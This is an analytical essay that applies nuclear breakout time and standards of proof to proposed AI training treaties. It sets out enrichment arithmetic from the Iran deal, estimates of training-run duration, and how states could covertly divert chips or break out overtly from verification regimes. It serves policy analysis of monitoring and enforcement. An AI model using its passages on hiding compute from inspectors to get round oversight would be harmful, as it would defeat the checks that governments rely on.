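# Breakout Time and Standards of Proof in AI Agreements

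## What breakout time and a standard of proof are

Breakout time is the time a state needs to obtain a capability that an arms-control agreement prohibits, measured from the day it decides to violate the agreement. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where the capability is enough fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium) for one weapon. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the JCPOA, aimed to keep breakout time at a year or more. A standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before someone acts on an accusation. The two ideas are related because a violator can keep working toward the prohibited capability while others gather evidence.

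Researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit how AI companies and governments train AI models. Governments enforcing these agreements would face the same difficulty. A government that sees signs of a forbidden project has to choose between acting on what it knows and gathering more evidence. How long it can safely spend gathering evidence depends on how fast the violator can progress.

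### The timing condition

A violator may break an agreement openly or covertly. In an overt breakout, it uses its declared facilities for the prohibited purpose, perhaps after sending the inspectors home. In a covert project, which nuclear writers call sneak-out, it uses undeclared facilities or hidden equipment. Overt breakout is usually quick because the best equipment is already in place, but the other parties notice almost at once. Covert projects tend to be slower because a hidden plant cannot be very large, but the other parties may learn of one late or never.

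Either way, they need time of their own. Detection delay is the time from the start of the violation to the first sign of it that reaches them. They then have to confirm that the sign means what it seems to mean, and decide what to do. Response lag follows: the time from that decision until the response takes effect, which for economic sanctions can be long. If the violation starts on the day the violator decides on it, the other parties can stop it only when

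detection delay + confirmation + decision + response lag < breakout time.

The response window is the breakout time minus the response lag. It is the period in which the parties can still usefully act on a finding. Suppose that breakout takes twelve months and the chosen response needs three months to take effect, which leaves a window of nine months. If the first sign of a violation arrives after four months, confirmation takes three and the decision takes one, the parties act with a month to spare. If they ask for another two months of inspections to be more certain, they act a month too late. A response with a lag of ten months would have a window of only two months, which would close before the first sign arrived. The window therefore depends on the response as well as the violation.

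### Standards of proof and the two errors

In English and American courts, the standard of proof depends on the type of case. A civil claimant generally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The usual reason given is that a wrongful conviction does more harm than a wrongful award of damages. An arms-control agreement can state its standard in similar words or as an evidentiary threshold, which is the probability of a violation above which the parties may respond in a given way.

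Such an agreement should have more than one threshold of proof. Asking a government to explain an odd pattern of electricity use does little harm to an innocent party, so a ten per cent suspicion might be enough to justify it. Cutting off its supply of chips does considerably more harm, but is still a reversible response, meaning one that the parties can lift with little lasting loss if the suspicion proves wrong. Bombing a data centre is irreversible. It therefore makes sense to allow an inspection on weak evidence and to require much stronger evidence for measures that do permanent damage.

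Any threshold allows two kinds of error. A false alarm is a response against a party that was complying. A missed violation is a real violation that the other parties fail to answer in time, even if they detected it early but confirmed it too late. With the same evidence, a lower threshold produces more false alarms and fewer missed violations. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but it usually takes time to collect, and a party that waits for it to avoid a false alarm may run out of time to respond to a real violation.

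### Training runs, FLOP, weights and chips

A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model. Its size is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) the computers perform, each a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. People write these totals as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is ten times as much computation as 10^25. According to *Model counts* by the research group Epoch AI, the first model with an estimated total above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 models of that size by the start of 2027.

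Training produces a set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. Running the model is called inference, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can do it. Weights play roughly the same role in an AI agreement as fissile material does in a nuclear one, except that a thief or an ally can copy weights without removing the original.

The chips vary in make and speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. H100-equivalents measure how fast a collection of chips can do the work of a training run, which is itself measured in FLOP.

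### Where agreements on AI stand

As of December 2026, no binding international agreement limits AI training. The nearest thing to a negotiation is a dialogue between the United States and China that came out of the May 2026 summit in Beijing between Presidents Trump and Xi. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written in the weeks after the summit, noted that Beijing had announced the government talks as a formal outcome but Washington had issued no parallel statement. Officials from the two countries had previously met in Geneva in May 2024, but those talks did not continue after the administration changed in Washington. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's analysts counted that as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments.

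Current US commitments are voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers of the most capable models to give the government up to 30 days of access before release for classified tests of the models' cyberattack capabilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more experience testing such models than any other part of the US government, but it cannot stop a release. Asia Society's analysts found a similar gap in China between those who can evaluate a model and those who have the authority to act. That gap would lengthen both confirmation and decision in the inequality above.

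Few observers expect the talks to produce a treaty soon. Asia Society's analysts foresaw one to two years of work towards a looser set of technical channels and confidence-building measures. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* would postpone red lines and restrictions on releasing models until the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust. However, in Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties*, the policy researcher Tim Fist observed that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had all supported having the option of a global slowdown or pause. That support falls well short of accepting a limit, and one has to look to proposals for the terms of an actual agreement.

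### The MIRI draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the most specific of these, a treaty text with commentary titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers can do it safely, which they think could take decades.

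Their draft bans every training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval in advance, and smaller ones need neither approval nor a report. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of finished models, including those that existed before the agreement, since a state could otherwise keep improving them. Scher and colleagues describe these numbers as best guesses, but the limits are strict. By the draft's estimates, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, and Grok-3 took a hundred times the limit, so the ban would have covered all three. The limits are this strict because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of about three a year on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use,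 so they would restrict research on AI algorithms too.

To make the limits enforceable, the coalition of member states would locate existing chips, track new ones and keep every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second at the draft's reference precision, so sixteen of them running at that rate would need two years to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP.

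The United States and China would do most of the checking. Before a run in the middle band, the country planning it would give its training code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP to a Coalition Technical Body. On-site inspectors from both countries would each have to approve the run in writing, and the technical body could order a pause if the model began to show worrying abilities. An Executive Council, with the two countries as its first members, would approve challenge inspections of suspected sites, modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The council's proactive decisions require consensus, so if approving an inspection counts as one, a council member could block an inspection of itself. The draft partly addresses this by supporting each country's own efforts to verify the other's compliance, including through satellites and other intelligence.

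Article II presumes that any AI development which breaks the training limits without authorisation is aimed at creating superintelligence. The other parties would need evidence of the size of the run and the missing approval, but they would not have to prove intent, which is often the hardest thing to establish. A government that lost track of a careless company would therefore face the same presumption as one racing for superintelligence. Article I does commit the parties to a dispute resolution process whose stated purpose is to minimise unnecessary "Protective Actions", so Scher and colleagues clearly had false alarms in mind.

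They also treat overt and covert violations separately. Chip tracking and inspections can expose a hidden project, but they don't prevent a state from openly breaking the rules. For open violations, the draft relies on export controls and on enforcement, which would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project by other means. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving the world's AI chips in existence might make breakout time too short for anyone to intervene. If states decommissioned the chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the more permissive version to keep the benefits of current AI. They were optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules would be enough, which depends partly on how governments behave under pressure.

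### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario with policy supplements. Its six authors, including Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, present it as a recommendation and say it is not their best guess about the future. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years.

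*A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a deal that begins with each country declaring its computing infrastructure and the whole world pausing all new training runs, probably through checks that data centres are only running inference on existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes under what the plan calls total research transparency, in which frontier companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models but do not release the weights. From then on, the main limit is on what a model can do. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the text, describes a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. *Plan A by AI 2040* also quotes a cap of fourfold annual growth in computing capacity, which for the United States comes to 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, and reports a near-total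 pause in new capabilities around 2035, when AI matches top human experts at almost all tasks.

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo proposes that each country regulate its own companies while the others verify what it is doing, with no world regulator. Chips would go to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect, and the project expects to bring all but a percent or two of existing chips under such control. As a last resort, the plan has "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its in Mongolia, so that each could expect to lose them to its rival if the deal collapsed and would destroy its own chips first.

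The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) uses "verification" broadly to mean the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. Both proposals need more of it than exists today. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years with a serious effort. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that by Plan A's own assessment many of the essential systems do not exist yet. He adds that even with good instruments, the parties would still have to trust the standards of evidence and the bodies that resolve disputes.

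*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has many proposals for making computing visible and for destroying it, but almost none for how governments would settle a disagreement in between. At one point in the plan's scenario, a Chinese company makes a worrying advance, regulators in the two countries disagree about the danger, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they reach a ban. The critique compares this with nuclear deterrence, where radar can show both sides whether missiles are in the air. With an AI project, experts may disagree about whether there is a danger at all. A reply from the Plan A side said that the team had debated how much structure to impose and preferred to let governments handle cases as they arose, which it considered a large improvement on having no deal. Governments would then have to agree during the dispute on how much proof they need,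 while the suspected project continued.

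## How nuclear breakout time is calculated and why one year was the goal

Nobody has negotiated a breakout time for AI, but the United States negotiated one for Iran's nuclear programme. Its negotiators started with the breakout time they wanted and worked back to how many centrifuges and how much uranium Iran could keep.

### Work divided by capacity

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that fuels a nuclear explosion. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons-grade uranium has about 90 per cent. Iran enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges, which gradually separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier isotope that makes up the rest. Centrifuges that enrich uranium to 5 per cent can also enrich it to 90 per cent, so inspectors cannot infer a plant's purpose from its equipment alone.

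Any estimate of breakout time starts with the amount of material needed for one weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, calls this amount a significant quantity. Its safeguards glossary defines it as roughly the amount from which one cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. Both figures allow for losses in manufacturing, and states with nuclear weapons have built them with less, as the Arms Control Association noted in *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020).

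Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Olli Heinonen, who once ran the IAEA's safeguards department, put the effort for one weapon at about 5,000 SWU from natural uranium in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a fact sheet from shortly before the 2015 deal. The rest is division:

breakout time = separative work still needed ÷ separative work the centrifuges do in a year.

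Iran was then running about 9,000 first-generation IR-1 centrifuges, each of which did up to 1 SWU a year. At that rate, 5,000 SWU would take 0.56 of a year, or between six and seven months. Another 9,000 IR-1s stood idle, and switching them on would have halved the time. Using faster machines would also have shortened it. Iran had installed about 1,000 newer IR-2m centrifuges, each rated at 5 SWU a year, which together could do the work of 5,000 IR-1s.

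A stock of partly enriched uranium also shortens the time, because much of the work has already gone into it. The newsletter strategicsimplicity, in *Coming Up Short*, uses a simple model to show by how much. Enrichment splits the feed into a product and leftover tails, and the uranium-235 in the two must add up to the uranium-235 in the feed. If x is the share of uranium-235 in each, then

feed ÷ product = (x_product − x_tails) ÷ (x_feed − x_tails).

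To go from 3.67 per cent to 90 per cent and leave tails of 1.5 per cent, the ratio is 88.5 ÷ 2.17, or about 41. The model takes a weapon's worth as 25 kilograms of 90 per cent uranium, which therefore needs about 1,000 kilograms of feed. The work comes from a standard formula,

SWU = product × V(x_product) + tails × V(x_tails) − feed × V(x_feed), with V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x ÷ (1 − x)),

which gives about 40 SWU per kilogram of product, or 1,000 SWU for the weapon. Natural uranium needs about five times as much, so a state that holds a tonne of 3.67 per cent uranium has already done some four-fifths of the work. Breakout time does not fall by quite that much, since the state would also need time to rearrange its centrifuges for higher enrichment. In the Washington Institute fact sheet, Iran's stock cut the estimate for 9,000 machines from six or seven months to three.

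### The three limits in the 2015 deal

In April 2015 Secretary of State John Kerry said that Iran's breakout time was two to three months and that the deal would extend it to a year, according to Iran Watch's *Secretary Kerry's Remarks on Nuclear Talks in Lausanne, Switzerland*. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz explained how at a White House briefing, excerpted by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). Iran would go from 19,000 centrifuges to about 5,000 in operation, all first-generation. It would reduce its stock of enriched uranium from 10,000 kilograms to 300 and enrich to no more than about 3.7 per cent. Moniz stressed that the one-year breakout time depended on all three limits together.

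Simple division supports him. The final deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 IR-1s, which at 1 SWU a year each would need almost exactly a year to produce a weapon's worth from natural uranium. But if Iran had kept a tonne of 3.67 per cent uranium, the same machines could have done the remaining 1,000 SWU in under two and a half months. The deal's 300-kilogram stockpile limit left Iran with less than a third of the feed for one weapon. In the strategicsimplicity model, Iran starts from these limits and installs two more cascades (linked groups of about 170 centrifuges) every month once it breaks out. It needs seven months to accumulate the missing feed and just under two more to reach 90 per cent, and reconfiguring the plant brings the total closer to a year.

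A former US nuclear security official, writing in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*, compared the variables to sliders. Negotiators could let Iran have more uranium in exchange for fewer centrifuges and keep breakout time the same. Their guidance was to reach one year and keep it there for a decade or more. Moniz also said they could adjust the quantities a little, but he called the one-year breakout time "an absolute, unshakeable requirement". The MIRI draft on AI works in the opposite order, starting from limits on FLOP and chips.

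### What the year was for, and how long it would last

President Obama described the purpose of the one-year goal in Iran Watch's *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework* (2015), saying that if Iran expelled the inspectors, broke the seals and went for a bomb, "we'd have over a year to respond". Moniz told a reporter that a dispute over access to a suspicious site would use up very little of that year. If Iran still refused access at the end of the process, that would count as a breach, and the United States could then restore sanctions or turn to other tools. Robert Einhorn, a former US negotiator, had earlier proposed a breakout time of at least six to twelve months to allow a robust international response, according to Brookings' *A Former U.S. Negotiator Maps the Iran End Game*. Kahl's *Inflection Point* defines breakout capability as the ability to produce the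 material for a bomb so quickly or so secretly that others could not detect it and respond in time.

Commentators disagreed about whether that took a year. Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015) argued that the United States could launch air strikes within days, so it made little difference whether breakout took six, 12 or 24 months. The former French ambassador François Nicoullaud, quoted in The National Interest's *Iran Talks*, asked why governments that failed to act in two months would succeed in six. Others feared a year was too short. In *The Iran Time Bomb*, which Derasat reprinted from the Washington Post, Michael Hayden, Heinonen and Ray Takeyh expected American agencies to spend months validating the evidence. The IAEA would then spend months negotiating access, and the Security Council would need months more to agree on sanctions, which would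 take still longer to hurt Iran's economy.

These critics had different responses in mind. Bombing can begin in days, while sanctions may take most of a year to have an effect, and the nuclear analyst David Albright warned that with a short breakout time military intervention would be the only response left. A one-year breakout time therefore kept sanctions, the slower and more reversible response, available. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) quotes Gary Samore, who had coordinated policy on weapons of mass destruction in Obama's first term, as saying that the administration needed the one-year figure to sell the deal to Congress and US allies. None of these officials derived twelve months from an estimate of how long a response would take. It looks more like a round number that was long enough to be useful and that Iran could be brought to accept.

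The one-year breakout time was also temporary, because the limits that produced it were due to start expiring in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Obama conceded in the NPR interview that by years 13 to 15 Iran could have advanced centrifuges and a breakout time close to zero. He argued that by then the United States would know far more about the programme and still have every option he had in 2015.

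The deal's public text did not show how fast breakout time would decline. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* said that limits on advanced machines would hold Iran's enrichment capacity steady in years 11 to 13. Iran's long-term enrichment plan, which the parties had negotiated but not published, allowed it to grow. After the Associated Press obtained a copy, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) reported that Iran could install 2,500 to 3,500 more advanced centrifuges in those years, raising its capacity from about 5,000 SWU a year to about 12,500. The institute put breakout time at the end of year 13 at four months. If breakout took one year at 5,000 SWU a year, it would take a little under five months at 12,500, before counting any stockpile.

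### How often inspectors need to look

A long breakout time is of little use if inspectors visit too rarely to notice that a breakout has begun. The IAEA therefore bases the frequency of its checks on each material's conversion time, which is the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal components of a weapon. The estimates assume that the state already has the necessary facilities, has tested the processes with substitute materials, and has built and tested the other parts of the weapon. They leave out the time needed for transport and final assembly.

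The IAEA's 2001 glossary then sets timeliness goals, which are the target times for detecting that a state has diverted material.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
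| Uranium below 20 per cent, or thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

These goals apply where the IAEA has not concluded that a state is free of undeclared nuclear activities; where it has, it may set longer ones. The columns match only loosely for the most dangerous material. A state that diverted highly enriched uranium metal just after a monthly inspection could finish making weapon components before the next one. Monthly inspections may deter a state that fears discovery, but they cannot guarantee that anyone would have time to stop it. The one-year goal for low-enriched uranium has a similar weakness, because a year is the slow end of the range and a capable state might need only three months.

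### What the estimate leaves out

A breakout estimate counts the material for one weapon, and one weapon would not be much of a deterrent. FPRI pointed out that Iran would have to test a device to convince anyone that it worked, and the test would use up its only one. By that reasoning, Iran would need material for at least two weapons, which Crisis Group reckoned would double the time. The objection was stronger in 2015 than by November 2024, when US intelligence judged that Iran's stock, if further enriched, would have been enough for more than a dozen weapons. A second and third could then have followed soon after the first.

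Iran would also have to turn the enriched gas into metal, shape the core, surround it with explosives and fit the result on a missile. Crisis Group allowed a further six to 18 months for this. In 2015, US intelligence estimated that everything apart from the fissile material would take about a year, but assumed that Iran could do this work while producing the material, so the total was still about a year. Defenders of the measure, including The National Interest, justified leaving these steps out by arguing that enrichment plants are hard to hide, while a state might develop a bomb or a missile in secret, so outsiders could reliably monitor only enrichment.

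The time Iran needed to finish a weapon hardly changed between 2015 and April 2022, when a State Department official again estimated that the steps after breakout would take about a year. But breakout time, the part that inspectors could watch, had fallen from a year to as little as a week.

The most serious gap in the one-year estimate is that it assumed Iran would use its declared plants. The US government thought Iran more likely to use secret ones, according to the Congressional Research Service. Iran had built both of its main enrichment plants, Natanz and Fordow, in secret and declared them only after Western intelligence exposed them. Moniz replied that the deal addressed this path by other means, with inspectors following the supply chain from the uranium mines onwards. A plant built entirely in secret would also need much longer than the declared ones. But the Washington Institute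 fact sheet warned that Iran could combine the two by taking low-enriched uranium from a declared plant to a small hidden one, which would then have to do only the last fifth of the enrichment work.

The number is less exact than the division suggests, because analysts disagree about how well the centrifuges run, how many would break and how quickly Iran could rearrange or add to them. In 2009 Ivan Oelrich and Ivanka Barzashka of the Federation of American Scientists estimated that 3,000 IR-1s at Fordow would need four years to make a weapon's worth from natural uranium, while Albright estimated about one year. The one-year figure for the 2015 deal assumed that Iran would leave its IR-2m machines in storage. If Iran reinstalled them, which the Institute for Science and International Security thought likely in a breakout, the estimate fell to seven months. The United States could test its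 assumptions about the IR-1, since it reportedly had its own cascade. Analysts had much less information about newer models, and by June 2020 estimates ranged from three to six months.

The Arms Control Association added that breakout time measures what a state can do, not what it intends. Iran's breakout time had been under six months for about four years before the deal, yet Iran had not rushed to build a bomb. But Obama argued that the deal was worth having whatever Iran intended, even if Iran remained implacably hostile, because the deal gave the United States time.

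### After 2018

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, and from July 2019 the IAEA found Iran exceeding the deal's limits. Iran then accumulated more uranium, enriched it further and installed faster centrifuges, all of which shortened its breakout time. In March 2022 a State Department official put breakout time at as little as one week, and in May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged it to be "probably less than one week".

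Returning to the 2015 limits would no longer have restored the one-year breakout time, because Iran had learned to build and run better centrifuges. The strategicsimplicity model estimates the effect from Iran's 2025 installation rate of about six cascades a month, using machines that each did around 6 SWU a year. One month's installation added some 6,000 SWU of annual capacity, more than the 2015 deal had let Iran operate in total. At that rate, breakout would take four to five months from the 2015 limits, and only six or seven if Iran first gave up every centrifuge and all its enriched uranium. The model assumes that Iran has the centrifuges or can make them at that rate. That may no longer be true, but a negotiator would need good evidence before relying on Iran being slower.

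Since the US and Israeli strikes of June 2025 and the further strikes that began in February 2026, neither half of the calculation has had a reliable input. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reported that the IAEA's figure of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent dates from 13 June 2025. The agency cannot establish how much there is now or where it is, though it believes the stock is still in Iran. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that a little over 200 kilograms lay underground at Isfahan, which is enough for about five weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran*. Iran's foreign minister has said that the material is buried under rubble and that Iran has no plan to recover it.

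Enrichment capacity is just as uncertain. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in November that Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites or enter an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025. The IAEA does not know exactly where that plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*. US and Iranian officials have said Iran has not resumed enrichment.

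Officials still give estimates, which can sound contradictory. US Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a senator in 2026 that Iran was "a small number of weeks" from weapons-grade uranium, according to JNS's *Iran 'frighteningly close' to weapons-grade uranium, US energy secretary says*. The Miami Herald reported that US intelligence estimates after the June 2025 strikes put Iran nine months to a year from a finished bomb. Wright's shorter estimate covered only enrichment.

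The formula for separative work shows that Wright's figure is plausible, if Iran can reach its uranium and has somewhere to enrich it. Enriching enough uranium for one weapon from 60 to 90 per cent, with tails of 20 per cent, takes only about 60 SWU, compared with 5,000 from natural uranium. A single cascade of 170 machines at 6 SWU each could do that in about three weeks if they ran perfectly. A plant that small would be far easier to hide than Natanz, so the argument that outsiders can reliably monitor enrichment is much weaker than in 2015.

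## How long a prohibited training run would take

The length of a training run is the FLOP it requires divided by the rate at which the available chips can perform them, just as enrichment time is the separative work required divided by the capacity of the centrifuges. Chips are standard products with published speeds, so outsiders know more about them than they did about Iran's centrifuges, but nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a dangerous model.

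### Computation divided by speed

The formula is

duration = FLOP required ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves in practice. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and 40 per cent is a reasonable round figure. At that rate, an H100-equivalent with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

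At that rate, the 16 chips that the MIRI draft allows in an unmonitored cluster do 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second. They would need about 156 million seconds, or five years, to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The table gives the same calculation for larger runs and for two much larger clusters, the sizes that Plan A uses for a covert project.

| FLOP required | 16 H100e | 500,000 H100e | 1.5 million H100e |
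|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 5 years | 83 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 10^26 | 500 years | 6 days | 2 days |
| 10^27 | 5,000 years | 58 days | 19 days |
| 10^28 | 50,000 years | 19 months | 6 months |

Actual runs have used fewer chips and taken longer. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so at 40 per cent utilisation the run used roughly 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Half a million H100-equivalents could repeat it in a day and a half. An Epoch AI researcher told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. If those were H100s, the run would take nearly five months by the same formula.

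Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and expects them to reach nine months around 2027. Runs longer than that make little economic sense, because a competitor who started later with better chips and algorithms would overtake them. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous commentary on the forum LessWrong, reports outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs.

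If an agreement had stopped chip production and research on algorithms, a violator would gain little by waiting for better chips or algorithms, so a training run of more than nine months might be worthwhile. But each extra month would also give the other parties more time to detect the run.

### What has to happen before the run

A developer needs chips, a building with enough power, and a design it has tested on a smaller scale. Getting any one of these ready can take longer than the run itself.

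Clusters are slow to build, and larger ones take longer. The projection in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of chips adds a year to the lead time. Large sites are also hard to hide. Half a million H100s would draw about 350 megawatts, excluding cooling, and Scher and colleagues list power consumption among the signs a coalition would look for. Even so, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected governments to have more success tracking chips than searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make the chips, so inspectors could follow them from the factory.

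Research may be the slowest stage, and it is the hardest to see from outside. gw cites a remark by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that the Spud model, from about March 2026, brought together two years of research. Much of this kind of research consists of small experiments. Sixteen chips could do 10^22 FLOP, the most that the MIRI draft exempts from reporting, in 18 days. The draft bans research that advances towards superintelligence, but inspectors would have little to find from a few experiments on a small cluster.

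A country could also do much of this work before deciding to violate the agreement. Breakout time starts at that decision, so it is much shorter for a country that already has the chips, the staff and a tested design than for one that has to acquire them.

### Declared data centres and hidden chips

In an overt breakout, a government expels the inspectors and trains on chips that are already installed and powered. If the agreement had let data centres keep running existing models, the government would mainly have to reconfigure the machines and start training. Plan A's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029. A country that put ten million of them on one run could finish 10^27 FLOP in three days, provided its network could keep that many chips busy. One million would take a month. The other parties would probably know within hours that something was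 wrong, but sanctions would be far too slow to stop the run.

A covert project is limited to the chips it can hide. Plan A's supplement on covert projects estimates how many chips China could divert if it started a year before the deal and both countries were competent. The 80 per cent interval is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and the median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. One branch of the scenario uses 500,000.

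These estimates depend on a standard of proof, because they cover what China could hide without giving the United States *unambiguous* evidence of a violation. American agencies might well have ambiguous evidence, such as missing shipments or a source they did not fully trust. If the United States were willing to act on that, China could safely hide less. The median also leaves out the chance that someone would discover the project once it was running.

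A stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents is small compared with what the industry now produces. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026. To rule out a project of the median size, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the world's chips.

Smuggling cases are the closest thing to a record of how much chip diversion outsiders can detect. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, used trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and China through other Asian countries between 2023 and 2025. At the 2025 price in the MIRI draft, 500,000 H100s would cost over $15 billion, more than a thousand times the value of those shipments. Kondi thinks the documented cases almost certainly understate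 the trade, and also describes an importer that bought $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and whose owners may have ties to China. Public records show that some diversion happens, but not whether anyone has managed it on the scale in Plan A. Intelligence agencies may know more, but a government hiding chips already on its territory would not need to move them across a border.

Plan A predicts that a covert project would progress slowly. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents in its scenario go to AI research and development, 200 times as many as a covert project with 500,000 would have. This gap is a good reason to doubt that the project could overtake the legal frontier, but it is less reassuring for an agreement with a fixed limit, like the MIRI draft. The same 500,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times that limit, in six days.

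### Chips that accumulate during a pause

Overt breakout gets faster if the world keeps making chips while an agreement holds. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that Plan A would make this problem much worse. The plan pauses software progress from about 2030 but lets computing capacity grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

Davidson is also concerned about an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do AI research could build better systems that do it faster still. Plan A estimates that ten times as much computing capacity makes this loop about five times faster. A hundredfold increase would then make it 25 times faster, and a ten-thousandfold increase about 600 times. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Algorithms would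 accumulate too, because companies would have to publish even those that the deal forbids them to use, and a violator could adopt them all at once.

The figure of one day is probably too low. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that if a research result takes a week to arrive, extra chips don't make it arrive sooner. Another argued that AI systems still acquire difficult new skills only through retraining, which would slow the whole process however quickly they produced ideas. Neither comment gives much reason to think that a large stock of chips would leave breakout time unchanged. Even if the speed-up in 2033 were five times instead of 25, a year would shrink to about ten weeks.

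The Plan A team's main reply is mutually assured compute destruction, under which chips would also need regular coded permission from the rival country to keep running. Davidson doubts that a government would destroy a violator's data centres if it meant losing its own as well, and even a few days of hesitation could be too long.

The team's reason for letting chips accumulate is that algorithms, unlike chips, leak to covert projects, so a hidden project gains little from legal progress that comes mainly from extra chips. Davidson leans towards freezing the stock of chips and letting software improve slowly, because governments could add chips later much more easily than they could destroy them. He accepts that this would help covert projects. The choice is therefore partly a trade-off between overt and covert breakout. More chips shorten the time an overt breakout would take, while better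 algorithms shorten both times but matter most to a project that cannot get more chips.

### What shortens a run

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated that better algorithms make models about three times as efficient each year, after removing the effects of competition and falling hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with an earlier estimate from Epoch AI and a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. All three imply that the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months.

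That agreement may be misleading. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews published estimates and finds rates from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its best guess, which includes training after the initial stage, is ten times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from two to 50. Suppose a model needs 10^27 FLOP today, which would take half a million H100-equivalents 58 days. A year later, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 29 days at the low end of the interval, six days at the best guess, and little more than one day at the high end.

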